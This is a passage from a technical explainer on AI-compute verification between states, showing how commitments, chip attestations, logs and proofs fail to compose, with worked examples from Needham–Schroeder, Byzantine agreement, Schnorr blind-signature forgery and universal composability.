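# How Security Guarantees Combine, and Fail to Combine, in AI Verification Systems

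## The parts of an AI verification system and the ways they are combined

AI verification means checking another party's claims about how it develops or uses AI systems. The claims may concern the computing power used to build a model, the data its developers trained it on, or the tests they ran before release. Companies make such claims to customers and regulators, but verification is hardest between states. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that the adversary is a well-resourced government trying to defeat the checks. They suggest picturing the United States and China verifying each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement.

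A state in that position would use several tools together: commitments to data, signed statements from chips, public logs and cryptographic proofs. Each tool has its own guarantee, but the guarantees together may not establish what the verifier wants to know. A small example helps show why.

### A declared training run

Two states that do not trust each other have agreed to limit the training of large AI models. State A, the prover, declares one training run of a million steps, which will use 10,000 named chips for 60 days. Each step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in response to a batch of data. State A saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights, after every 1,000 steps. The run therefore has 1,000 segments, each ending at a checkpoint, and the first segment starts from the initial weights.

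State A commits to the initial weights and to each checkpoint. Its chips sign attestations during the run. The commitments are recorded in a log, and a proof covers each segment of the run. State B, the verifier, checks all of this without seeing the weights.

State B mainly wants to know that the chips were busy, and has little interest in the declared model itself. Ten thousand chips running for 60 days provide 14.4 million chip-hours, and if the declared run used all of them, none were left for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets others verify it, and then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

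The proofs in this example need less computation than any that exist. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that one data-centre processor needs two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning on a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself takes. A million such steps would occupy one processor for roughly four to eight years. A thousand processors proving separate segments could finish in about three days, but the reported proving time is for a light kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. A step of a frontier training run already occupies thousands of chips, and a thousandfold overhead on that is infeasible. State B might have to re-run a sample of segments instead, and the problem of combination would remain.

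### What each part guarantees

A **commitment** is a short value that fixes a large piece of data. In the simplest construction, State A takes the weights $W$, picks a long random number $r$, and publishes the hash $c = H(r, W)$, which is perhaps 32 bytes long. To open the commitment later, State A reveals $r$ and $W$, and anyone can recompute the hash. The commitment is *binding* if State A cannot find different data that open the same $c$, and *hiding* if $c$ gives State B no usable information about $W$. Hiding requires $r$, because if the committed data were a public dataset and the hash had no random input, State B could guess the dataset, hash it, and compare. For large data the usual choice is a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets the prover open one chosen piece without revealing the rest.

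Binding guarantees only that the committed data can't be changed later. State A can commit to a million random numbers and claim they are a checkpoint, and the commitment will still be valid.

**Remote attestation.** The chip holds a private signing key, and the manufacturer has certified the matching public key. When State B sends a fresh random challenge, the chip signs a statement containing the challenge and a hash of the firmware and software it has loaded. State B learns that a genuine device loaded that software, provided the key has never left the chip and the manufacturer is honest. These are trust assumptions, which must be true of a person or device for the guarantee to hold at all. Scher and Thiergart treat the key as the main security issue for chips that attest to their own location, since anyone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They also warn that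 current AI chips may not be secure enough against a determined state.

**Append-only log.** The log operator arranges the commitments in a Merkle tree and signs the value at its root. A reader can ask for evidence that a given entry is in the tree and that today's tree extends yesterday's with nothing removed. For a tree of 1,000 entries, showing that one entry is included takes about ten hashes. The log shows that an entry existed by a certain date, but not that the entry is true. A dishonest operator can also show different versions of the log to different readers, which is known as a split view.

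**Proof.** For each segment, State A proves that it knows weights and training data that match the published commitments, and that running the declared program on those data for 1,000 steps turns the first checkpoint into the second. A *zero-knowledge* proof reveals nothing except that the statement being proved is true. As Xia and colleagues put it, the proof certifies the requested task only when the relation it encodes binds the model, the input and the computation. The proof gives State B no assurance about anything outside the statement.

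Every proof of this kind has a nonzero *soundness error*, the highest probability that a cheating prover can convince an honest verifier of a false statement. For most practical systems, the bound on this error holds only against provers with limited computing power. Cryptographers strictly call these systems "arguments", but "proofs" is also common. The error depends heavily on the method. For example, if State A falsified exactly one of the 1,000 segments and State B re-runs 50 chosen at random, State B has a 95% chance of missing it.

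Cryptographic proofs have far lower soundness errors. The sumcheck protocol, which Xia and colleagues describe as a building block of many proofs about neural networks, checks a prover's claim that a sum over $2^n$ terms has a certain value. In each of $n$ rounds, the verifier sends a random challenge and the prover answers with a polynomial of low degree $d$. The standard bound on the soundness error is $nd/|F|$, where $|F|$ is the size of the number system used in the calculation. With 30 rounds, degree 2 and 64-bit numbers, the bound is $60/2^{64}$, or about three in a billion billion.

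Sumcheck as just described is an *interactive* proof, which means the verifier has to be present and its challenges have to be unpredictable. A *non-interactive* proof is a single message that anyone can check at any time, which suits a treaty much better. The common way to get one is the Fiat–Shamir transform, which replaces the verifier's challenges with a hash of the conversation so far. A live verifier sees a failed attempt to cheat, but a cheat working against a hash function can fail in private, change something trivial, and try again as often as their computing budget allows. The soundness error therefore has to be small enough that cheating is still unlikely to succeed after all those attempts.

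### Ways of running the parts together

Suppose for now that the proofs are interactive and State B has 1,000 segments to check. In *sequential composition*, State B finishes one segment before starting the next. In *parallel composition*, all 1,000 sessions advance together, so State A sends every first message, then State B sends every first challenge, and so on to the end. In *concurrent composition*, the sessions overlap in an order that the adversary chooses. State A can pause session 17 at a difficult challenge, go through half of session 400, and use what it sees there to decide how to answer in session 17.

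Real systems tend to run sessions concurrently, because data centres work at different speeds and waiting for one slow session would delay the other 999. Different protocols can also overlap. While a proof session is open, chips are signing attestations and the log operator is signing tree roots, perhaps with related keys. Non-interactive proofs have no live challenges to interleave, but they can still share keys or a *trusted setup* with other protocols. A trusted setup is a set of public parameters that someone has to generate honestly before anyone can rely on the proofs.

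### A failure in which every part passes

Suppose State A carried out these million steps last year, before the agreement took effect, and kept the checkpoints and the data. It now declares the run as new. Over the 60 days, it publishes the old commitments on a plausible schedule, with proofs it prepared in advance. Meanwhile, it loads the approved training software on the 10,000 declared chips and uses it to train a different, forbidden model.

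| Part | What State B checks | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | Each one fixes a checkpoint | They fix last year's checkpoints |
| Attestations | Genuine chips loaded the approved software | They did, and ran it on other data |
| Log | The entries arrived in order and none has gone missing | They arrived in order, a year after the work |
| Proofs | Each segment follows from the one before | It does; the proof does not cover where or when |

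State B wrongly concludes that the declared chips performed the declared run, and its compute accounting is off by up to 14.4 million chip-hours, even though nobody has broken a cipher or stolen a key.

Let the four parts have error probabilities $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_4$. The chance that State B accepts while at least one of the four checked statements is false is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_3 + \varepsilon_4$, whether or not the errors are independent. In this failure, all four probabilities could be zero. Stronger cryptography in any single part would not have helped, because the four statements are true but do not imply a fifth, that the attested chips ran the computation that State A proved.

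An obvious way to link the parts is to have each chip sign State B's fresh challenge together with the commitment to the weights in its memory. How much assurance this gives depends on which software computes the commitment and on whether the key is still inside the chip. Each $\varepsilon$ also usually comes from an analysis of one part running by itself, and it may no longer hold if State A can interleave sessions or if two parts share a key. In that case, the sum above uses the wrong values. A combined system therefore needs statements that jointly imply the claim, and each part's guarantee must still hold when the parts run together.

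### Where matters stand in late 2026

Most verification systems of this kind have been proposed but not built. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed would need years of research and development before they could be used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a taxonomy published in April 2026, still rates cryptographic proof of training as requiring R&D. Researchers have since proposed fuller designs. For example, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a scheme that uses network taps and recomputation.

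Researchers have tested a few components in the laboratory. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments on AI accelerators in which limits on network bandwidth distinguished training from inference (running a finished model), and notes that the company Amodo has built a prototype of such a limit. According to Lawfare, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated how several parties can inspect the same code. These results about components are useful, but they do not test a chain of commitments, attestations, logs and proofs against a hostile state.

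China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI only in September 2026, under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites a Chinese commerce ministry briefing. They scheduled the next round for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. They have also discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, but VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that it was not yet operational.

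According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that month that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

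None of these arrangements lets one state check the other's training runs. Under a separate White House accord, AI companies that signed are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but this is a domestic arrangement and the auditors do not check anything for a foreign government. On 24 November, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that finding practical and mutually acceptable arrangements would take further research and testing. This suggests that no verification regime between the two countries was in force, though it does not prove that none exists anywhere.

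### The kinds of evidence

There is no working regime to study, so most of the evidence on combined guarantees comes from elsewhere. Theorems are the strongest evidence. They can establish that a protocol keeps its guarantee in every possible interleaving, or that no protocol of a certain kind can, but only for the protocol as written and under stated assumptions. Documented breaks of deployed systems show which mistakes competent engineers make, but not how often, because nobody counts the systems that were never attacked. Laboratory attacks on chips put an upper limit on the cost of extracting a key or forging an attestation, and a state may find a cheaper way.

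Monitoring of public logs shows how operators behave over years of real use, though mostly in settings where they had little to gain from a split view. Machine-checked analysis, in which software searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks, can find interactions that people overlook, but it misses whatever the model omits. Field trials in nuclear arms control come closest to the political setting, since hosts and inspectors each have reason to suspect the equipment, but the trials involved inspecting warheads rather than computations. Design studies of AI verification systems do address computations and can list every trust assumption a complete system would need, but the other kinds of evidence are needed to tell whether those assumptions would hold.

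## Theorems and attacks on sessions that run at the same time

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers on a network confirm each other's identity. Lowe (1995) showed in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* that an intruder can defeat it by taking part in two runs at once, without breaking any encryption or stealing a key. The protocol gives a weaker guarantee when two sessions are open than its designers intended for one.

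### Two runs of Needham–Schroeder

Each user has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message, and a private key that decrypts it. Write $\{m\}_K$ for the message $m$ encrypted with the public key $K$. If Alice wants to talk to Bob and they already know each other's public keys, the protocol comes down to three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob $\{N_A, \text{Alice}\}_{K_B}$, where $N_A$ is a nonce, a random number made for this run only.
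2. Bob replies with $\{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$, which adds a nonce of his own.
3. Alice returns $\{N_B\}_{K_B}$.

Only Bob can decrypt the first message, so when $N_A$ comes back, Alice concludes that she is talking to Bob. Bob draws the same conclusion about Alice when he gets $N_B$ back.

In Lowe's attack, the intruder is an ordinary user with a key $K_I$. Alice chooses to open a session with him, and he then opens a second session with Bob, pretending to be Alice.

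| Step | Session | Message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice and intruder | Alice sends $\{N_A, \text{Alice}\}_{K_I}$ | The intruder reads $N_A$ |
| 2 | "Alice" and Bob | The intruder sends $\{N_A, \text{Alice}\}_{K_B}$ | Bob thinks Alice is calling |
| 3 | "Alice" and Bob | Bob sends $\{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$ | The intruder intercepts it but cannot read it |
| 4 | Alice and intruder | The intruder forwards the same message to Alice | It looks like the reply she expects |
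| 5 | Alice and intruder | Alice sends $\{N_B\}_{K_I}$ | The intruder reads $N_B$ |
| 6 | "Alice" and Bob | The intruder sends $\{N_B\}_{K_B}$ | Bob accepts the intruder as Alice |

Alice follows the protocol throughout, and by doing so decrypts Bob's message for the intruder. Lowe points out that if Bob is a bank, the intruder can then use the two nonces to order a transfer out of Alice's account.

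The repair adds Bob's name to the second message, which becomes $\{\text{Bob}, N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$. At step 4 Alice finds Bob's name where she expects the intruder's, and stops. In 1995 Lowe only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe, leaving aside attacks on the encryption method itself. Lowe then used machine-checked analysis in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* to show that the repaired protocol is secure in a small system, and proved that the result extends to systems of any size.

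Adding names to messages does not stop every relay attack. In the chess grandmaster problem, a novice plays two grandmasters by post, with Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's moves into the second game and the second's replies into the first. The grandmasters are therefore playing each other, and the novice will either draw both games or win one. Adding names to the moves would not help, because the novice can read each move and rewrite it without the name. Lowe's intruder could not do this, because he had to forward a message he could not open. A company that falsely claimed to hold a certain model could use the novice's method by passing a verifier's questions to the real owner and sending back the answers. The verifier would have to cut the company off from outside help during the test, or time the replies precisely enough to detect the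 delay from forwarding.

### Zero-knowledge proofs side by side

Overlapping sessions can also hurt an honest prover. In the training example, State A agrees to prove claims about its weights because the proofs are supposed to reveal nothing beyond those claims. Cryptographers define this property using a *simulator*, an efficient program that works without the prover and produces conversations that no efficient test can tell from real ones. If State B could have made up the conversation itself, it learned nothing else from taking part.

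Goldreich and Krawczyk show in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* that, under the original definition, zero knowledge can fail when a prover runs two proofs, even if one follows the other. Their counterexample uses a set of random-looking strings that no efficient verifier can find unaided. The verifier sends a string. If the string is in the set, the prover reveals a secret. Otherwise, the prover sends back a random member of the set. A single run is harmless because the verifier will almost never send a member of the set, and the string it receives looks random. In a second run, the verifier can send that string back and learn the secret.

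A stronger definition solves this by requiring a simulator even for verifiers that start with extra information, including whatever they kept from earlier runs. Goldreich and Oren proved that zero-knowledge in this sense is preserved under sequential composition.

It does not always survive parallel composition. Goldreich and Krawczyk's second counterexample has a large family of hidden sets, each with a number, and two protocols that use them:

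- In the first protocol, the prover picks a number $i$ and reveals a secret if the verifier can produce a member of set $i$.
- In the second protocol, the verifier picks a number $j$ and the prover hands over a member of set $j$.

Each protocol is zero-knowledge by itself. When they run together, a cheating verifier waits for $i$, asks the prover for a member of that same set in the second protocol, and uses it to get the secret in the first. The verifier passes a message from one session to the other, as the chess novice does, but both sessions are with the same prover.

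The proof relies on no unproven assumption, but it uses a prover with unlimited computing power, and nobody would design such protocols for actual use. However, Goldreich and Krawczyk note that, under assumptions about hard problems, Feige and Shamir had found a protocol with an efficient prover that fails when run just twice in parallel.

Their result for more natural protocols concerns *black-box* simulators, which use the verifier only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs, as the simulators for all known zero-knowledge protocols did at the time. A three-message proof with negligible soundness error can have such a simulator only if an efficient algorithm could decide the statement without any prover. This covers the parallel versions of the classic zero-knowledge proofs, which designers wanted because running many copies at once makes cheating harder without adding rounds. The result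 shows that the usual method can't prove those versions safe, but it doesn't show that they leak anything.

The known repairs require extra messages. Goldreich and Krawczyk cite five-message proofs for every statement in NP (roughly, every statement with a short certificate that is easy to check), which work because the verifier keeps some of its random choices secret from the prover. Gupta, Gopal and colleagues (2012), in *A New Look at Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Generals*, recount a theorem that black-box simulation for concurrent sessions needs a number of rounds that grows with the security level. Dedić (2003), in *Concurrent Zero Knowledge in Polylogarithmic Rounds*, gives a construction in which that number grows slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the security level.

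### Signatures carried from one run to another

Suppose that State A, State B and several neutral organisations each keep a copy of the log and must agree on its latest root, even if some of them lie. This problem is called *Byzantine agreement*. Computer scientists usually describe it as a general sending an order to other officers, when any of them, including the general, may be a traitor. All the honest officers must settle on the same order, and if the general is honest, it must be the order the general gave.

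Without signatures, Byzantine agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the participants are honest. With signatures, a protocol run alone can tolerate any number of dishonest participants. Lindell, Lysyanskaya and Rabin (2004) proved in *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement* that even with signatures, a protocol needs more than two-thirds of the participants to be honest if it is to stay secure under parallel or concurrent composition, even of just two runs.

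The attack needs only three participants. An honest general signs "attack" in run 1 and "retreat" in run 2, and sends each order to two lieutenants, one of whom is a traitor. If there were only run 1, the traitor could not convincingly claim that the general had said "retreat", because he would have no signed order to show. With two runs, he can take the signed "retreat" from run 2 and present it in run 1. The honest lieutenant cannot tell that it came from another run, because the signature proves only who wrote the order. He now holds two conflicting orders with valid signatures, which in a single run would prove that the general was a traitor. Under a typical protocol, he then falls back on a default, and if the default is "retreat", he disobeys an honest general.

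Lindell and colleagues found that security can fail even when runs do not overlap. A deterministic protocol that takes $r$ rounds and tolerates corruption of a third or more of its participants can stay secure for at most $2r-1$ sequential runs, so a five-round protocol is limited to nine. Randomised protocols can avoid this limit. One of theirs stays secure for any polynomial number of sequential runs if fewer than half the participants are corrupt, and another tolerates any number of corrupt participants, but only in very small groups.

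These impossibility results assume that all runs share one set of keys and that nothing in a message identifies its run. Lindell and colleagues show that if each run has a unique session identifier that all participants know, agreement holds across any polynomial number of overlapping runs, with any number of traitors. For example, the general signs "run 1: attack", and a lieutenant in run 1 ignores any order marked "run 2". The participants must first agree on the identifier. Two parties can each contribute a fresh random number and use the pair, but agreeing is harder for a larger group that includes traitors.

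In *Composable Byzantine Agreements with Reorder Attacks*, Chen, Dong and colleagues studied agreement in parallel runs without identifiers. Their adversary corrupts $t$ of the $n$ participants and can redirect messages between runs on $c$ of the channels that connect honest participants. Agreement is possible only if $n > 3t$ and $n > 2c + 2t + 1$, and they construct protocols that work whenever both conditions hold. For example, ten participants, two of them corrupted, can tolerate redirection on two channels but not on three.

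Identifiers also don't prevent forgery once a key is stolen. Gupta and colleagues consider a machine that takes part in two runs, where the adversary controls its software only in the first. Programs on one machine can often read each other's data, so the adversary may copy the second run's signing key, even if each run has its own, and forge messages in that run with the correct identifier.

Whether the protocol has failed then depends on which machines its security definition covers. Lindell and colleagues count the whole machine as corrupt, so their definition guarantees it nothing. Gupta and colleagues argue that a machine which follows the rules in the second run should still reach agreement there, even if someone else has its key. Under their definition, no protocol is secure when just two runs happen in parallel and more than half the participants are corrupt, even if each run has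 a unique identifier. A verifier would face the same choice with a chip that runs the approved software faithfully after someone has copied its key.

### How 256 sessions yield 257 signatures

Lowe's intruder and the treacherous lieutenant both move a message to a session where it does not belong. An attacker can also combine answers from many sessions into a message that nobody sent in any of them, as in an attack on Schnorr blind signatures.

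In a blind signature scheme, the signer signs a message without seeing it, which is useful for digital cash and anonymous credentials. Schnorr's version works in a group of prime order $p$ with a fixed element $G$. Computing $xG$ from a number $x$ is easy, but going back from $xG$ to $x$ is infeasible (the discrete logarithm problem). The signer keeps $x$ secret and publishes $X = xG$. Leaving out the step that hides the message, a session has three moves:

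1. The signer picks a random $r$ and sends $R = rG$.
2. The user computes the challenge $c = H(R, m)$ for a message $m$ and sends $c$.
3. The signer returns $s = r + cx$, calculated modulo $p$.

The signature is the pair $(R, s)$, and anyone can check that $sG = R + cX$. A user who completes $\ell$ sessions should end up with at most $\ell$ valid signatures.

Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues (2020), in *On the (in)security of ROS*, showed how to get one more. ROS is the name of the algebraic problem that such a forger has to solve, and they found a fast solution for forgers with enough open sessions. If $p$ has 256 bits, the attacker opens 256 sessions, numbered 0 to 255, and collects all the values $R_0, \dots, R_{255}$ before sending any challenge. For each session $i$, the attacker prepares two messages, which give two different possible challenges $c_i^0$ and $c_i^1$, and then calculates

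$$\rho_i = \frac{2^i}{c_i^1 - c_i^0}, \qquad k = -\sum_i \rho_i c_i^0 .$$

These weights turn the choice of challenges into a binary number. Let $b_i$ be 0 if the attacker sends the first challenge in session $i$ and 1 if the attacker sends the second. Then

$$\sum_i \rho_i c_i^{b_i} + k = \sum_i 2^i b_i ,$$

and by choosing the 256 bits the attacker can make the right-hand side equal any number below $p$.

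Next the attacker picks the message to forge, $m^*$, and computes $R^* = \sum_i \rho_i R_i - kX$ and the challenge $c^* = H(R^*, m^*)$. The binary digits of $c^*$ determine which challenge to send in each session. If $c^*$ were 11, which is 1011 in binary, the attacker would send the second challenge in sessions 0, 1 and 3 and the first challenge in all the others. The signer answers each session correctly with $s_i$, and the attacker adds up $s^* = \sum_i \rho_i s_i$. This passes the check:

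$$s^*G = \sum_i \rho_i R_i + \Big(\sum_i \rho_i c_i^{b_i}\Big)X = (R^* + kX) + (c^* - k)X = R^* + c^*X .$$

The attacker now has the 256 signatures that the signer meant to issue and a 257th on $m^*$, without learning $x$. All the sessions must be open at the same time, because $c^*$ depends on every $R_i$ and the attacker must know $c^*$ before sending any challenge. If the signer finished each session before starting the next, the attacker would have to commit to the first bit before $R_1$ existed.

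With 256 open sessions, the forgery takes seconds on ordinary hardware. Benhamouda and colleagues also combine their method with an older algorithm that needs fewer sessions but more computation, roughly $2^{32}$ steps for 128 sessions. For 16 sessions, they cite an estimate of about $2^{55}$ steps. They observe that large web servers handle more than ten million connections at once, so a limit of a few hundred does not protect a server by itself.

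The attack does not contradict earlier theorems about blind Schnorr signatures, because the security proofs covered only sequential sessions or a small number of parallel ones. Running sessions one at a time remains a valid repair, and its security has been proved in an idealised model of the group. Larger groups, strict rate limits and frequent key changes only make the attack harder. Benhamouda and colleagues recommend other schemes, such as blind RSA, for large deployments. They had also listed Anonymous Credentials Light among the affected schemes, but clarified in February 2024 that the attack does not extend to it.

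### CoSi and its replacements

The same arithmetic undermines a scheme closer to AI verification. In 2016 Syta and colleagues presented CoSi, which lets thousands of witnesses co-sign a statement $m$, such as the latest root of a log, with one short signature. Each witness $j$ sends a value $r_jG$. A leader adds these up to get $R$ and announces the challenge $c = H(R, m)$, and each witness answers with $r_j + cx_j$. The sum of the answers is a Schnorr signature under the sum of the witnesses' public keys.

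CoSi had no security proof. In 2019, *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures*, by Drijvers, Edalatnejad and colleagues, showed that an attacker could forge a signature in about $2^{62}$ steps with 15 signing sessions open at once, and in fewer than $2^{45}$ steps with 127. A method that Benhamouda and colleagues published a year later removes most of that work for a dishonest leader who can keep 256 sessions open.

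Suppose State A operates the log and leads the signing. It opens 256 sessions on ordinary roots with an honest witness and obtains that witness's signature on a root the witness has never seen. State A can then use this root to give State B a split view, which the witnesses are supposed to prevent. Adding a session identifier to the hash would not help, because State A could choose the identifier for the forged root as freely as the root.

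Drijvers and colleagues found the same weakness in every known two-round scheme of this type, except those that use a pairing, an operation that takes more computation. Three of the weak schemes, BCJ, MWLD and MuSig, had been published with security proofs that all contained subtle errors. In an early version of their paper, Drijvers and colleagues proposed a replacement called DG-CoSi, but an anonymous referee found a flaw in its proof too. Even when competent cryptographers publish a proof, the theorem evidently remains in some doubt, at least until others have checked the proof.

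Their eventual replacement, mBCJ, has a security proof that assumes discrete logarithms are hard to compute and treats the hash as a random function. In their tests, 16,384 signers produced a signature in about two seconds, much as with CoSi, though small groups used 73% more processor time than with CoSi. Nick, Ruffing and Seurin note in *MuSig2* that mBCJ signatures are more than twice as large as Schnorr signatures. The revised MuSig instead adds a third round, in which signers commit to their values $r_jG$ before anyone reveals them, so a dishonest leader can no longer choose its own value after seeing the others.

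CoSi itself is provably secure if participants prove that they know their own secret keys and signing is either sequential or limited to a very small number of open sessions. A witness can enforce sequential signing on its own by refusing to start a session while another is open. It would also need to abandon an unfinished session and delete $r_j$ after a time limit. Otherwise, a dishonest leader could stop it from signing for anyone else by leaving one session unfinished.

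## Universal composability and what it guarantees

Each repair so far blocks a particular attack. Lowe added a name to one message, a session identifier stops a lieutenant from reusing a signed order, and a CoSi witness can refuse to sign in two sessions at once. Designers of a verification system can't rely on such repairs alone, because they don't know every protocol that will run beside theirs, and some may not exist yet. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) proposed a definition of security that a designer can check for one session of one protocol. A protocol that meets the definition stays secure whatever else is running.

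### A copied declaration

Suppose States A and B agree to declare how many AI chips they hold. Neither wants to go first, since the other could then adjust its own figure. So they exchange commitments to their figures and open them only after both commitments have arrived.

They use Pedersen's commitment scheme, which works in the same kind of group as Schnorr signatures. It has two public elements, $G_1$ and $G_2$, and nobody knows the number that multiplies one into the other. To commit to $x$, a state picks a random $r$ and sends

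$$C = xG_1 + rG_2 .$$

To open the commitment, the state reveals $x$ and $r$. The scheme is hiding because every possible $x$ has exactly one $r$ that gives the same $C$. It is also binding, because a state that could open $C$ with both $(x, r)$ and $(x', r')$ could use $(x - x')G_1 = (r' - r)G_2$ to calculate the number relating $G_1$ and $G_2$, which nobody is supposed to know.

State B commits to 400,000 chips and sends $C$. State A has 900,000 chips, but it picks a random $s$ and replies with $C' = C + sG_2$, which looks unrelated to $C$. When State B reveals 400,000 and $r$, State A reveals 400,000 and $r + s$, and its opening passes the check. State A has declared the same number of chips as State B, although it did not know that number when it committed. It could also have declared one chip fewer by subtracting $G_1$ from $C'$. Canetti's *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols*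 gives the example of a sealed-bid auction in which a cheat bids exactly one more than a rival.

The commitments are still hiding, because State A never learns State B's figure early, and binding, because State A can open $C'$ in only one way. But neither property requires the two figures to be independent. Including each state's name in the committed number would not help, because State A could add the difference between the names just as it can subtract a chip. Making State A open first would prevent this in a single exchange, but not if State B were opening the same commitment to a third state at the same time.

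Dolev, Dwork and Naor, in *Non-malleable cryptography*, defined a stronger property, non-malleability, and built schemes that have it without any trusted centre. If a commitment scheme is non-malleable, State A can't use State B's commitment to commit to a different but related figure, such as one chip fewer. The standard definition still allows an exact copy, but the states can rule that out by committing to their names along with their figures. A copy would then contain State B's name, which State A couldn't change. However, the standard definition doesn't cover commitments made under different protocols. Canetti describes a cheat who announces his own protocol, in which committing to $x$ means using the other party's scheme on $x - 1$. He can then resend $C$ unchanged, and under his rules it opens to one more than the original figure. People who have never heard of the first protocol are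 unlikely to notice.

### The real protocol and the ideal referee

Canetti's definition compares a protocol with an imaginary version of the same task, run by a referee whom everyone can trust. The comparison has five parts:

- The *ideal functionality* $F$ is the referee's set of instructions. Canetti and Fischlin, in *Universally Composable Commitments*, give the instructions for a commitment. When the committer hands over a value, the referee records it and tells the receiver only that a commitment exists. When the committer asks to open it, the referee sends the receiver the recorded value.
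- The *protocol* $\pi$ is what the parties actually run, without a referee.
- The *adversary* $\mathcal{A}$ attacks the protocol. It controls the dishonest parties and the delivery of messages.
- The *simulator* $\mathcal{S}$ is the attacker in the ideal version, where it can only deal with the referee.
- The *environment* $\mathcal{Z}$ stands for everything else, including other sessions, other protocols and the people using them. It chooses the honest parties' inputs, reads their outputs, and exchanges messages with the attacker at any point. At the end it outputs one bit, which is its guess about whether it has been dealing with the protocol or the referee.

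The protocol *UC-realises* $F$ if

$$\forall \mathcal{A}\;\; \exists \mathcal{S}\;\; \forall \mathcal{Z}: \quad \text{EXEC}_{\pi,\mathcal{A},\mathcal{Z}} \approx \text{EXEC}_{F,\mathcal{S},\mathcal{Z}} ,$$

where EXEC is the environment's output bit and all the programs are efficient. The sign $\approx$ means that the probabilities of outputting 1 are almost equal. For every constant $c$, they differ by less than $n^{-c}$ once the security parameter $n$ (roughly, the key length) is large enough. In words, anything an attacker can do to the protocol, some attacker could also have done to the referee, and no efficient observer can tell which happened. One simulator has to work for every environment, since it can't know what else will be running.

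Pedersen's scheme fails this test. The environment gives State B a random figure below a million, State A copies State B's commitment, and the environment outputs 1 if the two opened figures match. With the real protocol they always match. In the ideal version, the simulator has to give the referee a figure for State A before State B opens, when its only information is that State B has committed, so the figures match one time in a million. Any protocol that passes the test must therefore prevent this copying.

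An earlier definition of Canetti's let the environment supply inputs at the start and collect outputs at the end, but not intervene in between. That definition guarantees security only if no two sessions overlap. Letting the environment intervene throughout also prevents the simulator from using its usual technique, *rewinding*. Simulators for classic zero-knowledge proofs run the verifier until it sends a challenge, then restart it from an earlier point with a message prepared for that challenge. A simulator can't do this to an environment that may be in the middle of many other sessions.

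### Replacing one referee at a time

Suppose a protocol $\rho$ calls the referee $F$ many times, and $\pi$ UC-realises $F$. Let $\rho^{F \to \pi}$ be the protocol that replaces each of these calls with a session of $\pi$. Canetti's composition theorem states that for any attack on $\rho^{F \to \pi}$, there is a simulator for $\rho$ such that no efficient environment can tell the two executions apart. So if $\rho$ securely carries out some larger task using $F$, $\rho^{F \to \pi}$ also does so, using $\pi$ in place of $F$.

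Canetti and Fischlin use the theorem to build a zero-knowledge proof. The prover must show that a network of $n$ points contains a closed route that visits every point once. Any NP statement can be translated into this form. The prover shuffles the points and commits, through the referee, to the shuffle and to every entry in a table of the shuffled connections. The verifier then tosses a coin. On heads, the prover opens everything, which shows that the table matches the network. On tails, the prover opens only the entries along the route. A prover that knows no route passes with probability one half, so running $n$ copies in parallel reduces that probability to $2^{-n}$.

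When a referee holds the commitments, this proof is secure even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. The composition theorem then lets Canetti and Fischlin replace the referee with a real commitment scheme. The result is a parallel three-message proof. Goldreich and Krawczyk's impossibility theorem for such proofs does not apply here, because it does not cover protocols with a trusted setup, which this proof needs for its commitments.

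For a network of 100 points, the proof uses a million commitments for the table entries alone. To show that replacing $t$ referees with real sessions of $\pi$ is safe, Canetti considers a series of systems. The first has only referees, and each later system has one more real session than the one before, until all $t$ are real. If an environment can tell the first system from the last with advantage $\varepsilon$, it can tell some neighbouring pair apart with advantage at least $\varepsilon / t$. Those two systems differ in a single session, so one can build a new environment that runs everything else inside itself and leaves only that session outside. This new environment tells one session of $\pi$ from one referee with the same advantage, and the assumption about $\pi$ limits how large that advantage can be.

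It follows that $t$ sessions have at most $t$ times the error of one. If nobody can tell a single commitment from its referee with an advantage above $2^{-100}$, a million commitments have a total error of at most about $2^{-80}$. For protocols that meet the definition, State B therefore has a reason to trust each $\varepsilon$ in the training example's sum of errors even when the parts run together. But the argument requires that the session being replaced can be separated from the rest. Sessions that share a key or a setup need an extended version of the framework, as *GUC-Secure Commitments via Random Oracles* (2022) notes for trusted setups.

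### Why two states cannot do it alone

Canetti and Fischlin proved that no two-party commitment protocol can UC-realise the referee without trusted setup or outside help. Their proof shows that an attacker could use the simulator that UC security requires to break the protocol.

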